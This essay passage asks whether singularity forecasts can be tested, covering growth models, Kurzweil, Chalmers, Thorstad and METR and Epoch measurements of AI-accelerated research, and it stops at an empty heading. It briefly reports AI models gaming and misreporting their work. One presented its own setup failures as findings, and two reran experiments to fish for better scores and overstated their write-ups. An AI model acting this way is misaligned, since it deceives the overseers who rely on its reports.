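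After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko therefore replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast already looks doubtful. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the current population at around 8.3 billion, using UN data. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. They stood at 8.06 billion in 2023, and with some 70 million people added each year, they should also pass 8.23 billion by about now. The UN does not expect a peak until the mid-2080s.

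His paper also shows how poorly such data determine the date of a singularity. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had earlier tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000. They got an acceptable fit for each by adjusting the exponent slightly, between 0.88 and 1.14. Even with three centuries of good agreement, the date was uncertain by at least twenty years, and the fits could not show whether the singularity would happen at all.

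### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) extended the argument from people to technology, but with a different curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, yields better methods for producing the next, so progress speeds up. He adds that success attracts money and effort, which increases the acceleration itself. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil's law holds that another then takes over.

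Kurzweil's strongest example is computing. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies, from the mechanical devices of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. The figure took three years to double before 1950, two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and one year after that.

Kurzweil called the outcome "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but said that from a mathematical point of view there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, models computing power as proportional to what people know about building computers, and has that knowledge grow at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions produce ordinary exponential growth. If the resources devoted to computing also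 grow exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil pointed out that dW/dt = W², with W for knowledge, would give a true singularity, as in the doomsday equation. He rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched the data.

So the Singularity in his book is not a mathematical singularity, and no date follows from the shape of his curve. He had to choose thresholds to get his dates, such as the year when $1,000 buys as much computation as a human brain performs.

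Critics sometimes mistake Kurzweil's double exponential growth for hyperbolic growth. Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book on human enhancement, takes Kurzweil to say that progress will double in 14 years, then in 7 more, and so on, and objects that this soon becomes absurd. It does if each interval is half the one before, as in hyperbolic growth, because infinitely many doublings would then fit between 2000 and 2028. In Kurzweil's double exponential, the intervals shrink more slowly. The hundredth doubling takes about a tenth as long as the tenth, and the intervals add up to an unlimited time. Bess's objection therefore applies to Kurzweil's looser prose but not to his equations.

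The equations can be tested because they give a number for each year. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* estimates the capacity of the human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and says that $1,000 will buy this much around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card released in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Per dollar, this is about 200 times less than predicted, or about 25 times less with the cruder 8-bit arithmetic that AI programs can often use. The card was between four and seven years behind Kurzweil's curve, depending on what one counts as a calculation. One card is a rough check, but the result fits continued exponential growth better than the ever-faster growth he predicted. The miss is quite small for a forecast made almost two decades ahead, and a few years' delay would matter little to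 someone who cares only whether such machines arrive at all.

### The quarrel over milestones

To argue that change in general is accelerating, not just computing, Kurzweil relied on lists of great events, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between events get shorter toward the present.

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had studied such lists before Kurzweil's book came out. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes how he combined thirteen sources, including himself, into one set of "canonical milestones". Modis saw the same shrinking gaps between milestones as Kurzweil but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that most growth in nature is logistic, meaning it follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, slows after the midpoint and then levels off, as a bacterial population does in a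 dish. He put the midpoint for milestones at about 1990, which would mean that change has been slowing since then.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accused Kurzweil of "para-science" for neglecting precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. The charge has force because a milestone is an imprecise unit. A later chapter by Modis explains that the dates in Modis's own set are generally averages of clusters of events. Someone therefore had to decide which events belonged together.

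Kurzweil answered the S-curve objection with his law, which says that when one technology's curve levels off, a new one begins, so the whole series keeps climbing. This did happen in computing, five times by his count, but that does not guarantee it will happen again. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he also addressed the suspicion that he had picked milestones to suit himself. He plotted fifteen different lists, including Modis's, and all of them showed the acceleration.

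Using fifteen lists guards well against one compiler's bias but poorly against a bias that all the compilers share. They all live at the recent end of the timeline, so they will give the personal computer and the internet separate entries and put a hundred thousand years of stone toolmaking under one. A list compiled the same way in 1700 would probably have shown the gaps between entries shrinking toward 1700.

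In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis looked back after twenty years and tried to test whether change was accelerating exponentially. An exponential trend would have required new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. Under his logistic trend, the next milestone would come around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

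This would be a strong result if people had agreed beforehand on what counts as a milestone, but neither Kurzweil nor Modis wrote down a rule that a third person could apply. An admirer of Kurzweil could offer the smartphone of 2007 for the first date and the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, for the last. If historians eventually judge the AI systems of 2026 to be as important as the invention of writing, Modis's next milestone will have arrived about seven years early.

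### Looking for a singularity in the economy

Economists have a better unit. Output, wages and productivity have official definitions, and statisticians publish them whether or not the figures suit anybody's theory.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus argues that accelerating growth depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. Suppose a unit of medical care needs an hour of computing and an hour of nursing, which cost the same. Making the computing free halves the price once, and after that the price depends on the cost of nursing. But if computers can also do the nurse's work, cheaper computing keeps making care cheaper, and growth can keep accelerating.

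Nordhaus worked out how statistics should change as an economy approached the second situation, and checked these predictions mainly against American data. On the demand side, spending should shift toward the sectors where productivity rises fastest. In general it had not, and people were spending a growing share of their money on services such as health care and education, where productivity rises slowly. On the supply side, productivity growth should speed up, and so should wage growth, because each remaining worker would have more and more capital to work with, but neither had sped up. Two indicators were moving in the predicted direction. Owners of capital were receiving a rising share of national income, and computers and software made up a rising share of capital. Both were moving so slowly that simple extrapolation put a singularity roughly a century away.

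The tests are valuable because they could have given the opposite result and anyone can repeat them. But they detect an acceleration only once it shows up in the national accounts. Nordhaus's data also end before the current generation of AI.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. As in the doomsday equation, the growth rate can rise with size, but Roodman added random shocks whose effects carry over into later years, so the model produces a range of possible futures. Output becomes infinite in nearly all of them, and the median date is 2047.

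He did not believe in infinite output either. He took the result to mean that the system is unstable, and when he added natural resources that people can use up, the model allowed collapse as well as explosion. Growth was also faster during the industrial revolution than the model would predict, and it has been slower since the 1970s.

Changes in population growth probably explain the recent shortfall. For most of history, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, because higher output no longer led to more people. A curve fitted to twelve thousand years in which the loop mostly worked is a doubtful guide to decades in which it does not, unless something else, such as AI that does research, restores the loop.

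The latest figures show no such restoration yet. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in November, partly because of heavy corporate spending on AI. Growth at that rate would double output in about sixteen years if it lasted, but one good quarter is weak evidence, and the economy grew faster in 1984, by about 7% over the whole year. Productivity is better evidence, because building data centres raises output even if nobody finds a use for them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before. That is about the average since 1947, and at that pace output per hour takes 33 years to double.

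One of Nordhaus's two positive indicators has moved further. According to the International Business Times in December 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929. The rest includes some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed, so not all of it goes to owners of capital. A falling share for workers can also have causes unrelated to AI, such as weaker bargaining power. The fall is still consistent with Nordhaus's model, but the faster productivity growth that should accompany it is missing.

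Productivity growth has been ordinary while AI systems have improved quickly, but this may not count against the singularity. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep rising fast. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system, for example, must still decide who answers for its mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade its insurers. If they are right, a flat productivity figure is poor evidence about what AI systems can do.

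A run of ordinary years remains good evidence about whether change is accelerating, provided that change means change in how people live and work. Someone who holds this definition cannot count fast progress in the laboratory as the singularity and then excuse its absence everywhere else as a delay. At most they can forecast that the delay will end, and they need to say when, because otherwise any number of ordinary years would be compatible with the theory.

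A forecaster could make the claim testable by predicting that world output, adjusted for inflation, will double within some five-year period by 2045, the year Kurzweil chose. That requires growth of about 15% a year, against roughly 3% now. If 2045 passes without such a doubling, the forecast has failed. Some believers would object that output leaves out much of what matters, such as free software or a longer life, but they could choose another quantity, perhaps life expectancy or the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Kurzweil's own definition doesn't include a measurable quantity. Its standard is irreversible change, and a historian could reasonably argue that the singularity, by that standard, happened in the nineteenth century with the railway.

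## Can a singularity of superintelligence be tested?

Good and Vinge claimed that superintelligence will exist and that machines will improve very quickly through a feedback loop in which they design better machines. These claims need different tests, because either could be true without the other. Engineers might reach superintelligence after fifty years of ordinary work, without a feedback loop. A loop might also start but stop after a few rounds, before any machine surpassed the best human minds.

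### All the intellectual activities

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Read literally, this disqualifies a machine for even one trivial exception. A system that outdid every living scientist but wrote worse limericks than the best comic poet would fail. Announcements such as Musk's in November are therefore easy to refute, and the forecast is very hard to fulfil. A looser standard, such as "nearly all intellectual work", is more useful, but someone has to decide which kinds of work it includes.

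The list matters because the abilities of AI systems in 2026 are so uneven. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open claim about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. An AI succeeding where leading specialists had tried and failed comes close to what Good described, though only for that one activity.

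AI models have done worse at office work. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, tested whether they could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders checked the output against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye found in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the two best models met 65% of these requirements on average. One of the two, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment that allowed the models under study too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

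Epoch tested newer systems in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

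The mathematics is easier to check than the office work. A program can verify a proof line by line, so developers can train a model on many attempts and reward the correct ones, but no program can reliably check whether a chart makes its point. The evidence also differs because people hear about the conjectures that AI settles and seldom about the ones it tries and fails to settle, while Epoch counted every failure. Abilities vary even among checkable subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record in mathematics while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 at programming.

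Epoch's results refute the claim that superintelligence has arrived. They are weaker evidence about whether a feedback loop could start, because Good's argument depends on only one intellectual activity, designing machines, and a system that draws cluttered charts might still be very good at that.

Both sides can change the list of tasks to suit themselves. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now hand part of that work to AI. Dropping the task is sensible for a group studying what remains to be automated, but if testers keep removing tasks that machines have mastered, the score can stay below 100% for ever. An enthusiast can raise the score by counting only mathematics and programming as intelligence and dismissing the rest as taste.

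To prevent this, the two sides could fix the list in advance. They might draw 200 kinds of intellectual work at random from an official classification of occupations, recruit leading specialists in each, and have judges compare the work without knowing who or what produced it. If the machine won clearly in at least 190, it would be hard to deny that it was superintelligent. The threshold of 190 is arbitrary, but agreeing on it beforehand is better than letting someone choose one after seeing the results.

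### Deriving relativity from the knowledge of 1911

*'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a single, much harder task. A system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Judges could check its answer against Einstein's, which would not be in its training data.

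The cut-off year largely determines how hard the test is. By 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and had argued that the sun's gravity should bend starlight. Mathematicians had also developed the geometry of curved spaces. A system with a 1911 cut-off would therefore start with several of the main ingredients, while one with a 1904 cut-off would have a much harder task. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the system might fail for lack of training text. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a model.

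A pass would be strong evidence that AI can make deep discoveries in a science where no program can check the answer. It would not show superintelligence, because a human has already done the same thing. Hassabis proposed the test for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but the test covers only part of even that range.

### Chalmers's argument

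The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful case for an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises.

1. There will be AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. The brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation would be intelligent. Evolution also produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers ought to be able to do it too.
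2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards, within decades. People will probably create AI by a method that they can extend, for example by improving a program or running it on better hardware. Having children is a way of making human-level intelligence that parents cannot extend like this.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards. A machine that is better than people at designing machines will design one better than itself, which will do the same in turn.

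Chalmers's argument concludes that there will be AI++. Its third premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, then 73 rounds multiply intelligence by about a thousand. The thesis leaves open how long each round takes. The series would take less than a year and a half if each round lasted a week, but 73 years if each lasted a year.

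Chalmers qualified every step of his argument with "absent defeaters," by which he meant disasters, a lack of inclination to build such machines, and active efforts to stop them. A defender could blame any failed prediction on a defeater, but most defeaters are easy to observe. If human-level machines exist for a century in peacetime, with no ban and with companies still spending heavily to build more intelligent ones, and none appear, then the second or third premise is false.

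### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence would follow. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders must provide correspondingly strong evidence.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was mainly a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, and cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The comparison also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems.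 Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing, yet they did not design computers.

Thorstad also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity with far more money and people. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not help much, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

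Progress also faces physical obstacles. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, it runs at most ten times as fast.

Finally, intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in computer players' ratings.

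A defender has good replies to some of these objections. In the chess example, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds of winning rise exponentially. Neither description is truer, and without an agreed unit of intelligence nobody can say whether intelligence itself has grown linearly or exponentially. The lack of a unit is also a problem for Chalmers, whose thesis is about proportions.

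The bottleneck argument is compatible with very rapid progress. If AI made research ten times as fast for ten years, it would fit a century of progress into a decade, and most people who lived through it would consider that fast enough to call an explosion. Thorstad sets a higher standard because he is arguing against the prediction of a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human, which most advocates do expect. But most of his objections don't refute the weaker claim that machines will overtake the best people within a few years of matching them.

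### When does a feedback loop speed up?

Falling research productivity slows the self-improvement loop, and better researchers speed it up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as the design effort divided by the difficulty of the next step. A simple model shows which effect is stronger.

Let r be the number of times capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its capability. Each doubling of the total then takes twice as much research as the one before, but the AI is 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long.

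| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 30 years |

When r is 1.5, any number of doublings fits within about 41 months of the start. On paper, growth becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the doomsday equation. In practice, it would continue until it reached a limit, such as the supply of chips or the best possible algorithm. When r is 0.7, improvement never stops but keeps slowing down, even though AI is doing all the work.

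Ideas can therefore get harder to find while the loop still accelerates, as Thorstad's own figures for Moore's law show. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to keep this up rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. If transistors had been doing the research, growth would have accelerated explosively.

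But transistors were not doing the research, which is why Thorstad's strongest point is that intelligence lags behind computing. If it takes ten doublings of transistors to double the ability to do research, the relevant r falls to about 0.5 and the loop fizzles out.

Estimates for AI software lie on both sides of 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes about 50% longer than the one before, and at 3.6 it takes about a sixth as long. So a forecaster cannot tell from these estimates whether to expect an explosion.

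Research also needs computing power for experiments, which can raise the value of r needed for the loop to speed up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of the AI evaluation group METR uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power matter equally, so the speed of research rises only with the square root of the labour. If the number of chips stays fixed, r has to exceed 2 before the loop speeds up, and at an r of 1.5 each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. AI companies keep buying chips, so the threshold is probably lower than 2, but it is higher than 1 unless computing power grows as fast as the AI's own labour.

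### What METR and Epoch AI measured

METR has looked for the loop inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was a combined benchmark score, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI publishes.

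Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check the guess about the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the report very seriously, but concedes that people who look only at public models can see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he explains that this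 reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion too.

AI progress has sped up before, and no feedback loop is needed to explain it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, predict later results on four measures of capability. Three measures showed acceleration. Two straight lines fit them best, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The two lines beat the hyperbola, though several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside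 tools, showed no acceleration. A new way of training models is enough to explain this pattern.

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so they must be improving two to three times as fast. In the square-root model, this takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and squaring an uncertain number increases the uncertainty.

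Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of the pace does not show that it will compound, because progress speeds up when AI starts helping human researchers whether r is 0.7 or 1.5. The two cases can be told apart only later, when successive doublings start to take longer if r is 0.7 or less time if r is 1.5.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could supply the ideas as well as the labour. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes what amounts to a small version of Hassabis's test. Researchers had recently published a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch took two models that had never seen the paper on this method, gave each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time without internet access, and told them to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing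 one.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once the graders allowed for how much its technique slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved almost no gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Both write-ups made the work look more original and more successful than it was. Later models that probably had the paper in their training data still did not match its result, so they also had trouble carrying out a good idea.

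The result is weaker than it looks, because it concerns one invention and two models that their makers have since replaced. It is also compatible with METR's finding. If people at Anthropic choose the ideas and AI writes the code, runs the experiments and tunes the details, progress could double without any machine inventing anything. But the loop would then depend on people, whose number and judgement limit its speed.

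METR's latest survey of public models shows the same division. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about one hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. But when METR had the models design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

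The time horizon cannot simply stand in for "capability" in the returns model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The pace of progress in capability can therefore change even while the time horizon doubles steadily. Tests with clear answers may also overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks, which are the ones that matter to the loop, are messier than test questions.

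### Vinge's signs

In his 1993 paper, Vinge listed signs that people should see if the singularity was coming, and described what they should see if it was not.

One predicted sign of the singularity's approach was that automation would take over increasingly high-level work, until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work and "true technological unemployment" arrived. This has partly happened. AI now does much of the programming at the leading AI companies, and the share of US income going to employees has fallen. But Epoch's staff still have their jobs, and a smaller share of income going to employees doesn't mean that people are out of work.

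Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster. He said that when he started writing, a radical idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and that by 1993 the delay felt more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age, and he offered no way to measure the delay, so nobody can check this sign.

He expected the idea of the singularity to become commonplace, and it has, now that the heads of AI companies announce it in interviews. This is weak evidence for a singularity, because false ideas also become commonplace.

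Vinge gave a much more specific sign that the singularity was not coming. In his golden-age scenario, where designers fail to automate their own work, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, did stall around 2005. But chip makers put more processors on each chip, the number of transistors kept rising, and AI developers got the hardware they needed. Thorstad cites forecasters who think Moore's law has ended or will end this decade, so performance may still level off, but decades after Vinge's date.

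This counts modestly in Vinge's favour. He named an observation, with a cause and a date, that would have been evidence against his forecast, and on the whole it did not occur. Its absence removes one reason to expect the forecast to fail, but does not show that anything will "wake up". Vinge also protected the forecast by saying that the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, so a believer can treat signs as evidence when they appear and dismiss their absence.

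### Which results would refute the claims?

No amount of waiting can refute the claim that superintelligence will exist some day, because the claim has no deadline. Vinge made a more testable forecast when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast will have failed if specialists still clearly beat the best system at many kinds of intellectual work at the end of 2030.

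The fast loop can be tested sooner. If METR repeats its study of Anthropic in November 2027 and finds progress at four or more times the old pace, that would be strong evidence that the acceleration compounds, provided that extra computing power did not explain it. A pace still close to double would refute the naive extrapolation, though by Cotra's reasoning AI's help would have had to keep growing even to hold the pace steady. A pace below 1.5 times would suggest that ideas were running out faster than AI could find them. Since the current interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, a repeat study could not detect small changes, but it could probably distinguish two times the old pace from four.

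Forecasters can also make numerical forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By March, METR was estimating about 12 hours for a new model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original median but comes from a harder set of tasks. Any verdict on the forecast in the spring would have relied on a very imprecise estimate.

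Even when a threshold is written down, people can disagree about whether it has been met. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly caused by the automation of research. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed a separate early-warning threshold by July. Under the policy's definition, Anthropic judges whether automation is a plausible cause, and outsiders have not seen most of the evidence.

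Vinge's definition is also flexible. He allowed that people might become superhuman by working closely with computers, and thought that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. In 2031 a defender of his prediction could say that a scientist with an AI assistant had met the deadline, perhaps years earlier, or that a company had a superintelligence it had not released. To rule out both claims, the parties would have to agree now that only a machine working alone counts, and only if independent judges can test it.

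Vinge thought governments could not stop the singularity, because any country that held back would let someone else get there first. A government ban that stopped the research while it was still advancing, and kept it stopped for decades, would refute him. It would not necessarily refute Chalmers, who listed active prevention among the defeaters from the start.

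## What do predicted dates do for the belief?

Anyone can check Vinge's forecast against the year he gave, 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for three decades. Someone who says "within thirty years", and says it again every year, can never be proved wrong. Vinge wanted to avoid this "relative-time ambiguity".

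People also use a predicted date to decide what to do in the meantime. In February 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, by which time he thought the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would reach about 50%. The remark appears in a list of his old forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by AI Futures Project, the group he now works with.

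Planning requires a less precise date than testing the belief does. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it fails either when superintelligence arrives in 2027 or when it takes longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that either probability is high enough for governments to need a plan.

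Dates also make an event feel close enough to hope for or to fear. When Kokotajlo's group revised its forecasts in the winter of 2025–26, the Daily Mirror offered to reveal "exactly how long is left" until the end of humanity, although the forecasters had said that they could not confidently predict any particular year. Believing that the event will come "soon" is enough to sustain either feeling, and that belief sets no date by which the event must happen.

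### Dates for undefined events

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Two people who had bet in 2020 on whether AGI would arrive by 2026 could not settle the bet from these statements. The opening of VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) would not settle it either. It denies that a post-human Singularity has come but adds that "the threshold has clearly been crossed".

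Naming a test helps settle a forecast only if people also fix the test conditions. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted Huang's remark, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A forecast of "90% by the end of 2026" would be true only with the second setup.

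Kurzweil's best-known near-term date has the same problem. He predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it in writing will take it for a person. In 2025, researchers in San Diego instructed GPT-4.5 to play a character, and judges in five-minute conversations picked it as the human 73% of the time. By that standard, his prediction came true four years early. But the rules of his bet on the prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor require two-hour interviews, and a program that can keep up a character for five minutes may not manage two hours.

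Wording alone can move a predicted date by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people react to the two questions.

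Even one person's dates can refer to different events. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts includes a 2020 statement about a "point of no return" by 2030 and a 2023 statement about when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Mowshowitz lists six events that people date when they talk about timelines, including the point of no return, the arrival of particular capabilities, visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. Humanity could pass a point of no return years before or after a machine could do most remote jobs, so some of the change in Kokotajlo's dates may be due to a change in which event he was dating.

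### The record so far

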